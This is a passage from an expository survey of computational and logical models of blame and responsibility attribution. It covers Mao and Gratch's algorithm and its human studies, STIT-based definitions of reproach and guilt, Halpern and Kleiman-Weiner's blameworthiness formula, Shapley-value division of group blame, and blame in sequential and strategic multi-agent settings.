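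In one training exercise, a student playing a lieutenant orders a virtual sergeant to send two squads to reinforce another unit. The sergeant warns that this will split their forces and proposes sending one squad, but the lieutenant repeats the order. The sergeant says he is acting against his own recommendation and passes the order to a squad leader, who obeys. The algorithm, run from the sergeant's point of view, first assigns responsibility for the split to the squad leader, then to the sergeant, and finally to the lieutenant.

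The lieutenant's responsibility is high because he knew about the alternative and rejected it. If an agent chooses an option that has all the effects of another plus some extra ones, a rule infers that the agent intends at least one of the extra effects. Here the extra effect is the split, so the rule infers that the lieutenant intended it. But he might only have wanted to send a stronger reinforcement, and accepted the split as a side effect. The rule cannot infer this unless the plan library lists a stronger reinforcement as an effect.

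### How the model's verdicts compare with people's

Mao and Gratch tested the model on 48 computer science graduate students and staff at the University of Southern California. The participants read versions of a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe about a company whose new business programme harms the environment. Twelve participants read all four versions and the rest read two each, giving thirty responses per version. They answered questions about what the characters knew, wanted and intended, and whether anyone had been coerced. They also marked the lines of the story that supported each answer and rated, from 1 to 6, how much blame each character deserved.

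| Version | Mean blame: chairman | Mean blame: vice president | Agent the model holds responsible | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice president requests the programme and reports that it is harmless; chairman approves | 3.00 | 3.73 | vice president | low |
| Vice president warns of harm; chairman orders the programme | 5.63 | 3.77 | chairman | low |
| Vice president also proposes a harmless but less profitable alternative; chairman insists | 5.63 | 3.23 | chairman | low |
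| Chairman orders the programme but allows either of two methods; vice president picks the harmful one | 4.13 | 5.20 | vice president | high |

The model gave the majority's answer to all seventeen questions about the characters' minds and about coercion, and matched 446 of the 510 individual answers (87%). Mao and Gratch report an average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.732. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and values between 0.6 and 0.8 conventionally count as substantial. The model's rules also matched participants' judgments about which lines of the story were relevant to an answer 85% of the time, on average.

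In every version, the model also identified the character whom people blamed more, but it was much less accurate about how much blame that character deserved. The chairman received the highest ratings in the study, 5.63 out of 6, in the two versions where the model gave him only a low degree of responsibility. By its rules, he intended the profits but not the environmental harm, which was a side effect.

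Ten of the thirty participants who read the second version thought the chairman did intend the harm, but this does not explain the gap. Even if all ten had given him the maximum of 6, the other twenty must have averaged about 5.4 for the overall mean to reach 5.63. These twenty blamed him heavily for harm they thought he had not intended. The negligence branch of Malle and colleagues' theory fits this result better, since the chairman knew about the harm and could have prevented it, and people may well have thought he had a duty to do so. Mao and Gratch mention that Melissen had added a model of negligence to theirs.

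More recent work also gives intention a smaller role. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), annotators are instructed to consider whether an agent contributed to a bad outcome, whether it could have acted otherwise, what it knew or controlled, and whether it had a relevant role or duty, and then to rate its responsibility as none, low, medium or high. These criteria don't include intention, and the chairman's responsibility would probably be high under them.

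In the fourth version, the model's verdict is close to people's for a doubtful reason. The vice president chooses a simple method that causes harm over a complex one that does not. Both methods raise profits equally, so the rule about extra effects implies that she intended the harm. Mao and Gratch designed the story so that her preference had nothing to do with the environment. She presumably chose the simple method because it was easier, but the encoding does not list ease as an effect.

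The study also raises doubts about the rule that treats accepting an order as evidence of coercion. In the second version, 8 of 30 participants said that the chairman had not coerced the vice president. Four of them cited the line in which she simply says "Ok" and carries out the order, which suggests that they expected her to argue. When she proposed an alternative, only one participant said that she had not been coerced. Mao and Gratch's rule does not require a threat or consider the consequences of refusing. An agent that gladly carries out a harmful order can therefore escape blame if nobody heard its opinion beforehand.

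A second experiment, with 27 participants from the same university, used a scenario about a firing squad of ten marksmen. In the first three versions, only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The table compares the verdicts on blame with those of two simpler rules.

| Version | Most common human verdict | Mao and Gratch's model | Blame the direct cause | Blame the highest authority |
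|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commander | all marksmen | all marksmen | marksman with live bullets | no verdict |
| Commander gives the order | commander | commander | marksman with live bullets | commander |
| Marksmen refuse, commander insists, they shoot | commander | commander | marksman with live bullets | commander |
| Each marksman chooses live bullets or blanks | those with live bullets, with or without the commander | those with live bullets | those with live bullets | commander |

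When there was no commander, 19 of the 27 participants blamed all the marksmen. Nine of the ten could not have killed the prisoner, but the model assigns them blame for a failed attempt, and people seem to have reasoned similarly. In the last version, participants were divided over whether to include the commander in the blame, so Mao and Gratch count their model's answer as a partial match. They also compared their model with Chockler and Halpern's numerical model of blame, which matched the majority only when there was no commander.

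Mao and Gratch's model did better overall than the alternatives, but the test was fairly narrow. It used four variants of one story, and blaming the highest authority worked just as well in two of them. For the company experiment, Mao and Gratch used their own rules to guide how they varied the story. This is a good way to test whether people respond to intention and coercion, but it may miss considerations that the rules leave out.

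### Guilt and reproach in logic

Emiliano Lorini and his colleagues define blame-like emotions in STIT logic (short for "seeing to it that"), which describes what agents' choices make true. In *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*, Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014) apply it to how agents attribute responsibility to themselves and others, and to the guilt, pride, approval and disapproval that result. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) credits them with a distinction between active and passive responsibility. An agent is actively responsible if its choice ensured an outcome that was not inevitable. It is passively responsible if the outcome occurred and the agent could have prevented it.

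B is actively responsible for taking D's pallet. If another robot sees a pallet sliding off a shelf, could easily stop it and drives on, it is passively responsible for the fall. Passive responsibility helps account for neglected duties, which do not appear in a moral model that records only performed conducts. To assign it, the observer needs to know what the agent could have done instead.

Guiraud, Longin and colleagues, in *The face of emotions*, combine belief, goals, ideals and responsibility in a logic of speech acts that express emotions. With these ingredients, reproach has a short definition:

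`Reproach_i,j(φ) = Ideal_i(¬φ) ∧ Bel_i(Cd_j(φ))`

Here φ is a state of affairs, ¬φ is its opposite, and `Cd_j(φ)` means that φ is true and agent j could have prevented it. Agent i reproaches agent j for φ when φ goes against i's ideals and i believes that j could have prevented it. If i and j are the same agent, the formula defines guilt. Replacing the ideal with a goal turns guilt into regret, so a robot whose goal was to finish by noon could regret a detour without feeling guilty. The definition therefore depends on distinguishing what an agent wants from what it values morally. Lorini formalises this distinction in *On the logical foundations of moral agency*.

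Let φ be "D has no pallet". A reproaches B if A has the ideal that D should have its pallet and believes that B could have left it in place. The formula requires only that A believe this, so A could be wrong. If D's pallet was going to another customer at 10:01 anyway, B could not have prevented D from being without a pallet for most of the morning.

The short definition does not mention foresight. If a faulty scanner told B that the pallet was free, B could still have left it alone, so A may reproach B for a loss that B had no reason to expect. The 2014 paper has a richer notion of knowledge that could help here, distinguishing what an agent knows before choosing, after choosing but before learning the others' choices, and once all choices are public. At 10:05 B may know that its choice deprived D, but a fair judge would also consider what B knew at 9:59.

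Intention is missing too. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) refines Jan Broersen's classification of responsibility into causal, informational and motivational, which roughly correspond to bringing something about, doing so knowingly and doing so intentionally. Its logic can express all three, along with obligations. This is closer to what psychologists say people consider when assigning blame, but implementing it requires many more facts about each agent.

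### What each approach treats as given

Mao and Gratch's program infers what agents knew and intended from a plan library, a chain of command, and a record of what the agents did and said. Lorini's logics start from a model that already specifies each agent's beliefs, ideals and available choices, and determine which emotions and responsibilities follow. A programmer could combine the two by using Mao and Gratch's rules to supply some of the beliefs that Lorini's definitions require. Malle and colleagues' theory can guide the order of the steps, but the programmer has to supply the data structures.

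Only Malle and colleagues begin with a norm. Mao and Gratch begin with an outcome that the observer finds undesirable, and use a utility value to represent how undesirable it is. Suppose B takes D's pallet and returns it before D needs it. B has broken the norm "no taking", so A can move on to the other questions in Malle and colleagues' list. But if nothing undesirable has happened to D, Mao and Gratch's attribution algorithm has no outcome to assess.

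Mao and Gratch's algorithm and the short definition of reproach also differ on the firing squad. When the marksmen refuse and then give in, the algorithm assigns blame only to the commander. Under the short definition, an observer who knew who had the live bullets could also reproach that marksman, because the prisoner would have lived if he had kept refusing. Most participants blamed only the commander, so the definition is too broad as a description of how people judge. But it may be closer to what some people think the marksman deserves, since many moral traditions reject following orders as a complete excuse. An observer who did not know who had the live bullets could not reproach any particular marksman for the death, but could still reproach each of them for shooting if shooting at the prisoner went against its ideals.

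These definitions also treat "could have prevented" as a yes-or-no condition, whereas *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) defines degrees of blameworthiness.

### Belief, emotion and demand

Suppose A has answered all these questions correctly and believes that B is blameworthy. It is debatable whether A already blames B, because philosophers have not reached a consensus on what blame is (Brink and Nelkin, 2024). Some identify it with negatively evaluating the target as blameworthy, and others with emotions such as resentment and indignation.

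The belief account works well for blame without strong feeling. An auditor can blame a long-dead official for a bankruptcy without being angry at anyone. The account also makes it easy to say when blame is mistaken, which is when the belief is false. However, a woman might tell her brother that he is to blame for ruining the holiday but that she no longer blames him. If blame were only the belief that he is blameworthy, she would be contradicting herself, and she does not seem to be.

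The philosopher Peter French makes a similar point with a remark quoted in *Individual and Collective Responsibility*. He argues that one can consistently claim that the murderer Charles Manson is to blame, that he cannot be blamed, and that we do blame him. The first claim is about what Manson caused, the second about whether our emotional response is warranted, and the third about whether we respond that way.

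The sister's remark shows that one ordinary sense of "blame" requires more than a belief, but the extra part does not have to be a feeling. She may have stopped expecting an apology, or she may trust her brother to plan the next holiday. Weiner's theory does not settle whether blame includes a feeling either. Even if people get angry when they think someone could have controlled an outcome, the anger could be part of blame or an effect of it.

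In Lorini's approach, A reproaches B only if A holds the relevant ideal as well as a belief about B. If A knows that the warehouse forbids taking reserved stock but does not care about reservations, it can believe that B broke the rule without reproaching B. This requirement captures some of what makes blame personal, but the formula does not represent any feeling, and an agent could satisfy it without changing how it behaves towards B. Even where Mao and Gratch use the word "blame", their algorithm's outputs are also best understood as beliefs about blameworthiness.

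A demand is easier to program than resentment, because it can be a message. A could ask B to return the pallet or to explain itself, and the program could specify which replies would be adequate. But a demand is not enough for blame either, since A might make one only to impress a supervisor. A could also blame B without telling it. A program should therefore store the belief separately from any message that expresses it.

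Voiklis and Malle treat public criticism as a separate decision. A person first considers whether the evidence warrants it, and may still keep quiet because of their role or a fear of retaliation. In one study, participants rated 28 acts of moral criticism, such as chiding and lashing out. The acts differed mainly in intensity and in whether the critic addressed the offender or other people. In other studies, participants disapproved of criticism that was too harsh for the offence but were more tolerant of criticism that was too mild. Robot C's norm "ask first" could regulate the same decision by limiting the messages A may send, but not what A may believe about B.

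## How much blame, and how a group shares it

An agent often could not have ruled out a bad outcome but could have made it less likely, perhaps at some cost to itself. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner combine the change in probability and the cost into a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1.

### Causal models

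To find out how much difference an action made, we need to know what would have happened without it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use structural causal models, which can be drawn as circles for variables, with an arrow from each variable to any other it directly affects. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. The diagram has arrows from the lever to two other circles, one for the five deaths and one for the single death.

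Each circle also has an equation that gives its value. If A is 1 when the bystander pulls the lever and 0 when he does not, the equations are:

- `O1 = 1 − A` (the five die if he does nothing)
- `O2 = A` (the one dies if he pulls the lever)

Background factors outside the model, such as whatever makes the bystander pull the lever, supply the starting values. The arrows never form a loop, so a program can calculate each variable in turn. To find out what would have happened if the bystander had acted differently, the program removes any arrows into the lever's circle, sets A to its other value and recalculates. This is called an intervention.

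When there is a backup, we can't test whether an act caused an outcome just by changing the act and seeing whether the outcome changes. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but if she had not thrown, Billy would have shattered it with his own rock. Suzy's throw still caused the bottle to shatter. The definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl therefore lets us hold other variables at their actual values during the test. Billy did not in fact throw, so if we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle does not shatter.

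### The degree of blameworthiness

Suppose an agent performed action a when it could have performed a′, and φ is a bad outcome. The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ relative to a′ is

`δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N`

where δ is the probability of φ given a minus its probability given a′, or zero if that difference is negative. The cost `c` covers such things as effort, time, danger and emotional strain. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and it sets how much costs matter. The agent's overall degree is the highest value for any alternative, so the formula compares the agent with the option that makes its choice look worst.

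Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example in which six people will die if an agent does not pull a lever. If the agent pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of 0.2. The agent does nothing. Its degree of blameworthiness for the five deaths is 0, because it could not have prevented them. For the sixth, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the degree is 0.8 if both options cost the same. If pulling the lever costs 2 more than doing nothing and N is 10, the degree is 0.8 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.64.

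The choice of N can matter more than the facts of the case. The same agent's degree of blame is 0.16 when N is 2.5 and 0.784 when N is 100. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that N depends on the situation and that the discount for cost is somewhat subjective. They introduce the discount with the case of Bob, who could certainly have saved Tom, but only by giving up his own life. We do not usually blame Bob for Tom's death.

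The degree of blame also depends on how the modeller describes the outcome. For "all six people die" it is 0.8, but for "at least one person dies" it is 0, since someone dies either way. In the ordinary trolley problem, a bystander who pulls the lever has a degree of 1 for the death on the side track, even though most people think pulling it is reasonable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that many people would call this bystander responsible for the death without blaming him for it.

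Comparing costs can produce odd results too. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019) describes a man on his way to buy a ¥1,000 wheelchair for his ill child, who could instead use the money to pay a medical bill for someone in need. If he buys the wheelchair, helping would have cost him no more than the wheelchair did, so the formula doesn't reduce his blame. If he keeps the money, helping would have cost him ¥1,000 more than doing nothing, so the formula does reduce it. Under the formula, he is therefore more to blame for buying the wheelchair than for doing nothing. The paper suggests that the absolute cost of helping is probably a better measure in such cases.

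### Whose beliefs to use

The probabilities come from an epistemic state, which here consists of the causal models someone considers possible, a probability for each, and a utility function over outcomes. This is often the agent's own state just before it acted. If a faulty scanner showed D's pallet as free, and B saw only a 2% chance that taking it would deprive anyone, B's degree is at most 0.02.

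But an agent's own beliefs may not excuse it. Suppose a drunk driver thinks that driving home carries a 1% risk of an accident, when a sober person would put the risk at 20%, and he runs over a pedestrian. If a taxi carried no such risk and cost no more, his degree of blame is 0.01 by his own beliefs and 0.2 by the sober person's. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think we clearly should not use the driver's own estimate, or that of a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning that it can kill patients with a heart condition. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so whoever applies it has to decide which beliefs the agent ought to have had.

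The formula leaves out the actual outcome. A drunk driver who gets home safely has the same degree of blameworthiness for a fatal accident as one who kills somebody. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite experiments by Fiery Cushman in which people's judgments of whether an act was wrong depended largely on the agent's state of mind, while judgments about punishment also depended on the result. The degree of blameworthiness is closer to a judgment of wrongness.

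The degree of blame can depend heavily on whose beliefs we use, as a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt shows. Jones poisons Smith, intending to kill him, and Smith dies. Black was waiting nearby, ready to persuade Jones to shoot Smith if Jones did not use the poison. Jones's degree of blame is 0 if we use the beliefs of an observer who is certain that Black would have succeeded, because Smith was going to die anyway. It may be close to 1 if we use the beliefs of Jones, who knows nothing about Black.

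### Intended outcomes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately and assume that agents try to maximise their expected utility. An agent intended an action if it had at least one alternative and expected none to be better. Roughly, it intended to affect an outcome if it would have had no reason to perform the action if that outcome had already been settled.

In one example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Sibella is having lunch with Rufus. Louis intends to kill Rufus, because he would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway. He does not intend to kill Sibella, because he would still plant it if she were certain to survive.

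Now suppose Louis wants both of them dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing each death separately would therefore wrongly imply that he intended neither. The full definition instead uses a minimal set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were all going to happen anyway. Here that set contains both deaths, so he intends both. When an action could turn out in several ways, the agent intends the result it likes best. For example, a surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to cure the patient, even if the patient dies.

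This definition handles Mao and Gratch's company story better than their own rule does. If the vice president chose the harmful method because it was easier, she would have chosen it even if it had not harmed the environment, so she did not intend the harm. The chairman who ignored a warning did not intend it either, but his degree of blameworthiness is high, because he expected harm if the programme went ahead and none if it did not. This matches the heavy blame participants gave him, as long as the modeller does not count lost profit as a large cost.

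The result can still depend on how the modeller chooses the variables. In another version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and only the body of the man on it will stop the trolley. If the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, an agent who pulls the lever intends to hit him but does not intend his death. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends his death.

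Praise requires intention, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare a praiseworthy act only with a default such as doing nothing. If any alternative could serve as the comparison, Bob would deserve full praise for Tom's survival simply for not shooting him. Da Rocha Costa's judgment rules have this problem, since they let A praise B for every act that is not theft. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's published formula for degrees of praise needs correcting, because it can give values above 1 on a scale that should stop there. For example, it can give 1.1 when an act raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.5, its cost is 2 higher than the default's, and the parameter corresponding to N is 10.

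### A hundred fishermen

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) apply the individual formula to a hundred fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so each decides he may as well overfish too. All hundred do, and the fish die out.

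A fisherman's choice makes a difference only if exactly nine of the others overfish. Suppose he thinks that each of the other 99 has a one-in-five chance of overfishing, independently of the rest. The probability that exactly nine do so is about 0.0017, so his degree of blameworthiness is at most 0.0017. If he thinks the others are more likely to overfish, this limit is lower still. We can't dismiss his beliefs as unreasonable, because he correctly predicted what would happen. Under the formula, every fisherman is almost blameless, although together they destroyed the fish.

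Friedenberg and Halpern respond by considering what groups of agents could have done together. The fishermen might have lobbied for a legal limit on catches, or installed sensors to monitor one another. A full causal model of every such effort would be very hard to build. They therefore represent each effort by the epistemic state it would produce and by what it would cost the group, including the cost of organising it. The group's degree of blameworthiness is

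`δ × (N − extra cost of coordinating) / N`

where δ is now the reduction in the probability of the bad outcome. As before, the group's degree is the highest value for any alternative it could have brought about.

Suppose a patrol would have reduced the probability of collapse from 1 to 0.1, and N is 10. If organising it would have cost 1, the group's degree of blame is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the fishermen had no common language and organising it would have cost 9, the degree is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The degree depends on whether a patrol was feasible and what it would have cost, not on whether the fishermen would have wanted one.

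This lets a careless group escape blame too easily. If the fishermen had thrown away their radios last year, coordination would be harder now, and the measure would assign them less blame for the loss of the fish. A fair judge would also consider the decision to throw away the radios. The model allows only one action per agent, so the modeller would have to assess that decision separately.

### Dividing the blame

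Friedenberg and Halpern divide a group's blame among its members with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the benefits of cooperation. They set three conditions. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group (efficiency). Renaming the agents must not change anyone's share (symmetry). If an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one situation as in another, its share in the first must be at least as large (strong monotonicity). H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three.

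An agent's share of the blame is the increase in group blame when it joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join one at a time.

Suppose a shelf collapses while robots 1, 2 and 3 stand by. Robots 1 and 2 could have braced it together, which would have reduced the probability of collapse by 0.6. With robot 3 guiding them, the reduction would have been 0.9. No other combination of robots could have helped, and coordinating would have had no downside. Group blame is therefore 0.9 for all three robots, 0.6 for robots 1 and 2 together, and 0 for every other subset.

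| Order of joining | Robot 1 adds | Robot 2 adds | Robot 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Robots 1 and 2 receive 0.4 each and robot 3 receives 0.1, which adds up to 0.9. This seems fair if all three did nothing. But suppose robot 1 had asked for help and robot 2 had refused. The group could still have braced the shelf, so robot 1 receives as much blame as robot 2 unless the modeller enters the refusal as a cost.

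Friedenberg and Halpern's own example is a committee of seven that rejects a bill all its members want to pass. The bill needs four votes, but some members gain by voting no as long as it passes without them. Member 1 votes no. She thinks that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that n members could have raised everyone's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000. Each other row in the table changes one detail of her case.

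| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's degree | Member's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | changing her vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | pressure costs 150n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | others had a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 3 thinks the group could have done less than member 1 thinks it could, so the group's blame falls. Her own share rises, because her vote matters more if pressure does not work well. Member 6 voted for the bill but still receives a little blame, since she could have pressed the others to do the same.

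Each row of the table uses that member's own beliefs and costs, so the individual degrees are not shares of a single total. Efficiency holds only within one epistemic state, so dividing the committee's blame into shares that add up requires choosing one set of beliefs and costs for everybody.

### How far to trust the shares

If all hundred fishermen are alike and the group's degree is 1, each receives 0.01. In a group of a thousand, each would receive 0.001 for the same disaster. Efficiency and symmetry require this division, but it partly brings back the problem the group measure was meant to solve. A program that ignored degrees below 0.05 would excuse every member of any group of more than twenty equal offenders.

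The philosopher David Cooper would reject the requirement that the shares add up. He argues that a group may be to blame without each member having a definite part of the blame. Friedenberg and Halpern report his comparison with a stew, whose flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, so nobody can say how much each one supplied. Courts sometimes avoid dividing liability too. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full damages from any one of the wrongdoers, who must then try to collect from the others. Friedenberg and Halpern think this shows that legal penalties depend on more than blameworthiness.

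Hana Chockler and Halpern's older measure of responsibility, which Mao and Gratch used as a comparison, scores each agent separately instead of dividing a fixed total. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe it, an agent's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other changes needed before its own choice would decide the result. Each of the six voters on the winning side of a 6–5 vote has a responsibility of 1, while each of the eleven in an 11–0 vote has 1/6. Each of the hundred fishermen has 1/91, because ninety others would have to hold back before one man's choice mattered. If only ten had overfished, each would have a responsibility of 1.

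This measure prevents a small group from diluting its members' responsibility, but members can still reduce their own by recruiting others. If the ten fishermen persuade ten more to join them, each one's responsibility falls from 1 to 1/11. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic and co-authors, 2022) argues that a method should take into account an agent's ability to manipulate its own degree of responsibility.

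The Shapley value depends on inputs that the modeller chooses. Friedenberg and Halpern's committee figures fit an N of 5,000. Doubling N to 10,000, with everything else unchanged, raises the group's degree of blame from 0.390 to about 0.42 and member 1's from 0.073 to about 0.105. Her share grows by more than 40%, although her vote and beliefs are the same, because the cost of changing her vote reduces her blame less when N is larger. The modeller also chooses the costs of coordination, which are harder to check because they describe efforts that nobody made. Friedenberg and Halpern planned experiments on whether the difficulty of coordinating affects how people blame groups.

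### Blame over a sequence of decisions

Most agents act more than once, and their early choices affect what others can do later. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies blame in a multi-agent Markov decision process. At each step, all the agents choose actions, the group receives a reward, and the state of the world changes with probabilities that depend on those actions. The blame to be divided is how far the expected reward from the agents' actual behaviour falls short of the expected reward under perfect cooperation.

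Suppose robot B can hold one end of a heavy crate, which earns 10 if robot A lifts the other end and nothing otherwise. B can instead carry small boxes alone, which earns 1 whatever A does. A stays idle. If B holds the crate, the shortfall from the 10 they could have earned together is 10. If B sensibly carries boxes, the shortfall is only 9.

| Method | B's blame if it holds the crate | B's blame if it carries boxes | Total blame if B carries boxes |
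|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Average participation | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

The Shapley value assigns B much more blame for carrying boxes, the better choice, than for holding the crate. When B holds the crate, A could fix everything by lifting, so A gets most of the blame. When B carries boxes, neither robot could improve the result alone, so they share the blame equally. Triantafyllou and colleagues say that a method should satisfy "performance monotonicity", which means that an agent's blame does not rise when it does better and the others do not change. The Shapley value lacks this property, so an agent trying to avoid blame might prefer to perform worse.

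Marginal contribution assigns each agent blame equal to the improvement it could have made by itself. It rewards B for carrying boxes, but in that case it assigns no blame to anyone for a shortfall of 9. If B holds the crate, marginal contribution assigns 10 to A and 1 to B, which together exceed the shortfall. The Banzhaf index, a relative of the Shapley value that gives equal weight to every subset, can also assign too much blame. If four agents all choose wrongly and any two of them could have prevented the shortfall, it assigns three-eighths of the shortfall to each agent, or one and a half times the shortfall in total.

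No method can avoid all of these faults. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that performance monotonicity is incompatible with three other conditions taken together: blame adds up to the shortfall, equal contributors receive equal blame, and an agent that contributes nothing to the shortfall receives none. Changing the example so that carrying boxes earns nothing shows why. When B holds the crate, A alone accounts for the shortfall of 10, so B's blame must be 0. When B carries boxes, the robots are in equal positions, so each must receive blame of 5. But the result is the same in both cases, so performance monotonicity requires B's blame to be the same.

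Average participation is a proposed compromise. For each non-empty subset of agents, it divides the improvement the subset could have made equally among the members who matter to some possible improvement. It then averages each agent's shares over all the subsets. The method satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity and never assigns more than the shortfall, but it leaves some of the shortfall unassigned.

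A judge may also be unsure how the agents behave. Triantafyllou and colleagues require that uncertainty never increase an agent's blame, adapting the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. One way to guarantee this is to calculate the agent's blame under every policy it might plausibly have followed and use the lowest figure. In their simulations, using the best estimate of each policy typically blamed an agent too much, while the cautious method assigned less blame as uncertainty grew.

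### Effects that pass through other agents

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of an action's effect comes from the way other agents respond to it. In the paper's simulation, an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. If a different recommendation would probably have saved the patient, the reason may be that the other treatment was better, or only that the clinician would have overridden the recommendation.

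To isolate the effect that comes through the clinician, the analysis first simulates what the clinician would have done after the other recommendation. It then reruns the original case with the AI's actual recommendations and the clinician's simulated actions, so any improvement must have come through the clinician. Even when the clinician had fairly high trust in the AI, close to 40% of the AI's most consequential actions had most of their effect through the clinician.

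Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, suggest using such measurements to divide blame. In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment failed. Overriding the recommendation would have given the patient an 82% chance of success. They attribute 54.4% of the effect of overriding it to changes in the patient's condition and 45.6% to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards. They then use the Shapley value to divide the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI.

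A clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI could not be expected to predict its responses. If we leave out the part of the effect that depends on those responses, the clinician bears 73.5% of the blame for the decision. This figure assumes that the clinician could have predicted everything else, including the changes in the patient, which is probably more than anyone treating sepsis could do.

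Another of their experiments shows why an agent's share of an effect can differ from its share of the blame. A language model instructs two simulated actors that collect and deliver objects. The experimenters make one actor pick up a different object, and the language model responds by sending that actor to a different destination. The method gives the language model a score of zero because the model affects the world only through the actors. If we read these scores as blame, a commander who only gives orders could never be blamed. Mao and Gratch's algorithm, by contrast, would pass responsibility up to a commander who coerced the act.

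All of these counterfactual figures depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Different causal models can fit the same record of events but give different answers about what would have happened otherwise. To get a single answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the possible values of each variable have a fixed order, and that raising the random factor behind a variable never moves the variable backwards in that order. In an earlier test, deliberately using the wrong order could make their estimates much less accurate.

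### Blame in strategic games

Naumov and Tao's *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018) uses logic to define blame without probabilities in games where agents choose their actions at the same time. It bases blame on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are responsible for something only if they could have done otherwise. A coalition is to blame for an outcome if its members had a joint strategy that would have prevented it.

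On this definition, any coalition of at least 91 fishermen is to blame for the loss of the fish, because if they all held back, at most nine others could overfish. A coalition of 90 or fewer is not to blame, because it could not have guaranteed a different result. The group is therefore at fault but no individual fisherman is, and the definition provides no way to divide the blame among them.

Naumov and Tao give axioms for reasoning about such blame together with necessity, and prove them sound and complete, meaning that all valid formulas, and no others, can be proved from them. A program could use the axioms to check whether one statement about blame follows from others. The rules for reasoning about blame change if one player can see what another has done. *Blameworthiness in Security Games* (2019) considers an attacker who knows the defender's strategy before choosing a target. In these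 games, unlike in ordinary strategic games, the defender's blame can be defined in terms of the attacker's blame and necessity.

*The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* adds costs by labelling each statement of blame with a level of sacrifice. If a coalition could have prevented the harm for ¥1,000, that amount indicates how blameworthy the coalition is, and there is no N to choose. Naumov and Yew (2019), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, use the same kind of game to define ethical dilemmas and prove that blame alone is not enough to express them. They expect, but did not prove, that a program could decide whether any given formula in their logic is valid if sacrifices are rational numbers.

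### What the calculations cost

An individual's degree of blameworthiness is fairly easy to compute. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the computation time grows only polynomially with the number of situations the agent considers possible and the number of actions open to it. But the number of situations can be enormous. A fisherman who lists every combination of choices by the other 99 has 2⁹⁹ situations to consider, unless he only needs to count how many overfish.

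Deciding whether an act was part of the cause of an outcome is harder. The problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which computer scientists generally believe is harder than NP. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intended an outcome is equally hard. The question of intention becomes manageable if only a few outcomes matter to the agent, which they think is usual in practice.

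The Shapley value needs a figure for every subset of agents. A committee of seven has 128 subsets, but a group of a hundred fishermen has about 10³⁰. If the fishermen are interchangeable, one figure for each group size is enough. In a sequential problem, the program must also work out the best policy for each subset. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic call scaling to more agents and richer environments one of the most important steps still to take. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, reduce the work with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising possibilities instead of checking them all. They calculate responsibility from the causes the search finds, so if the search misses an agent's part in the outcome, that agent may be assigned too little responsibility.

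## From judgments of others to decisions

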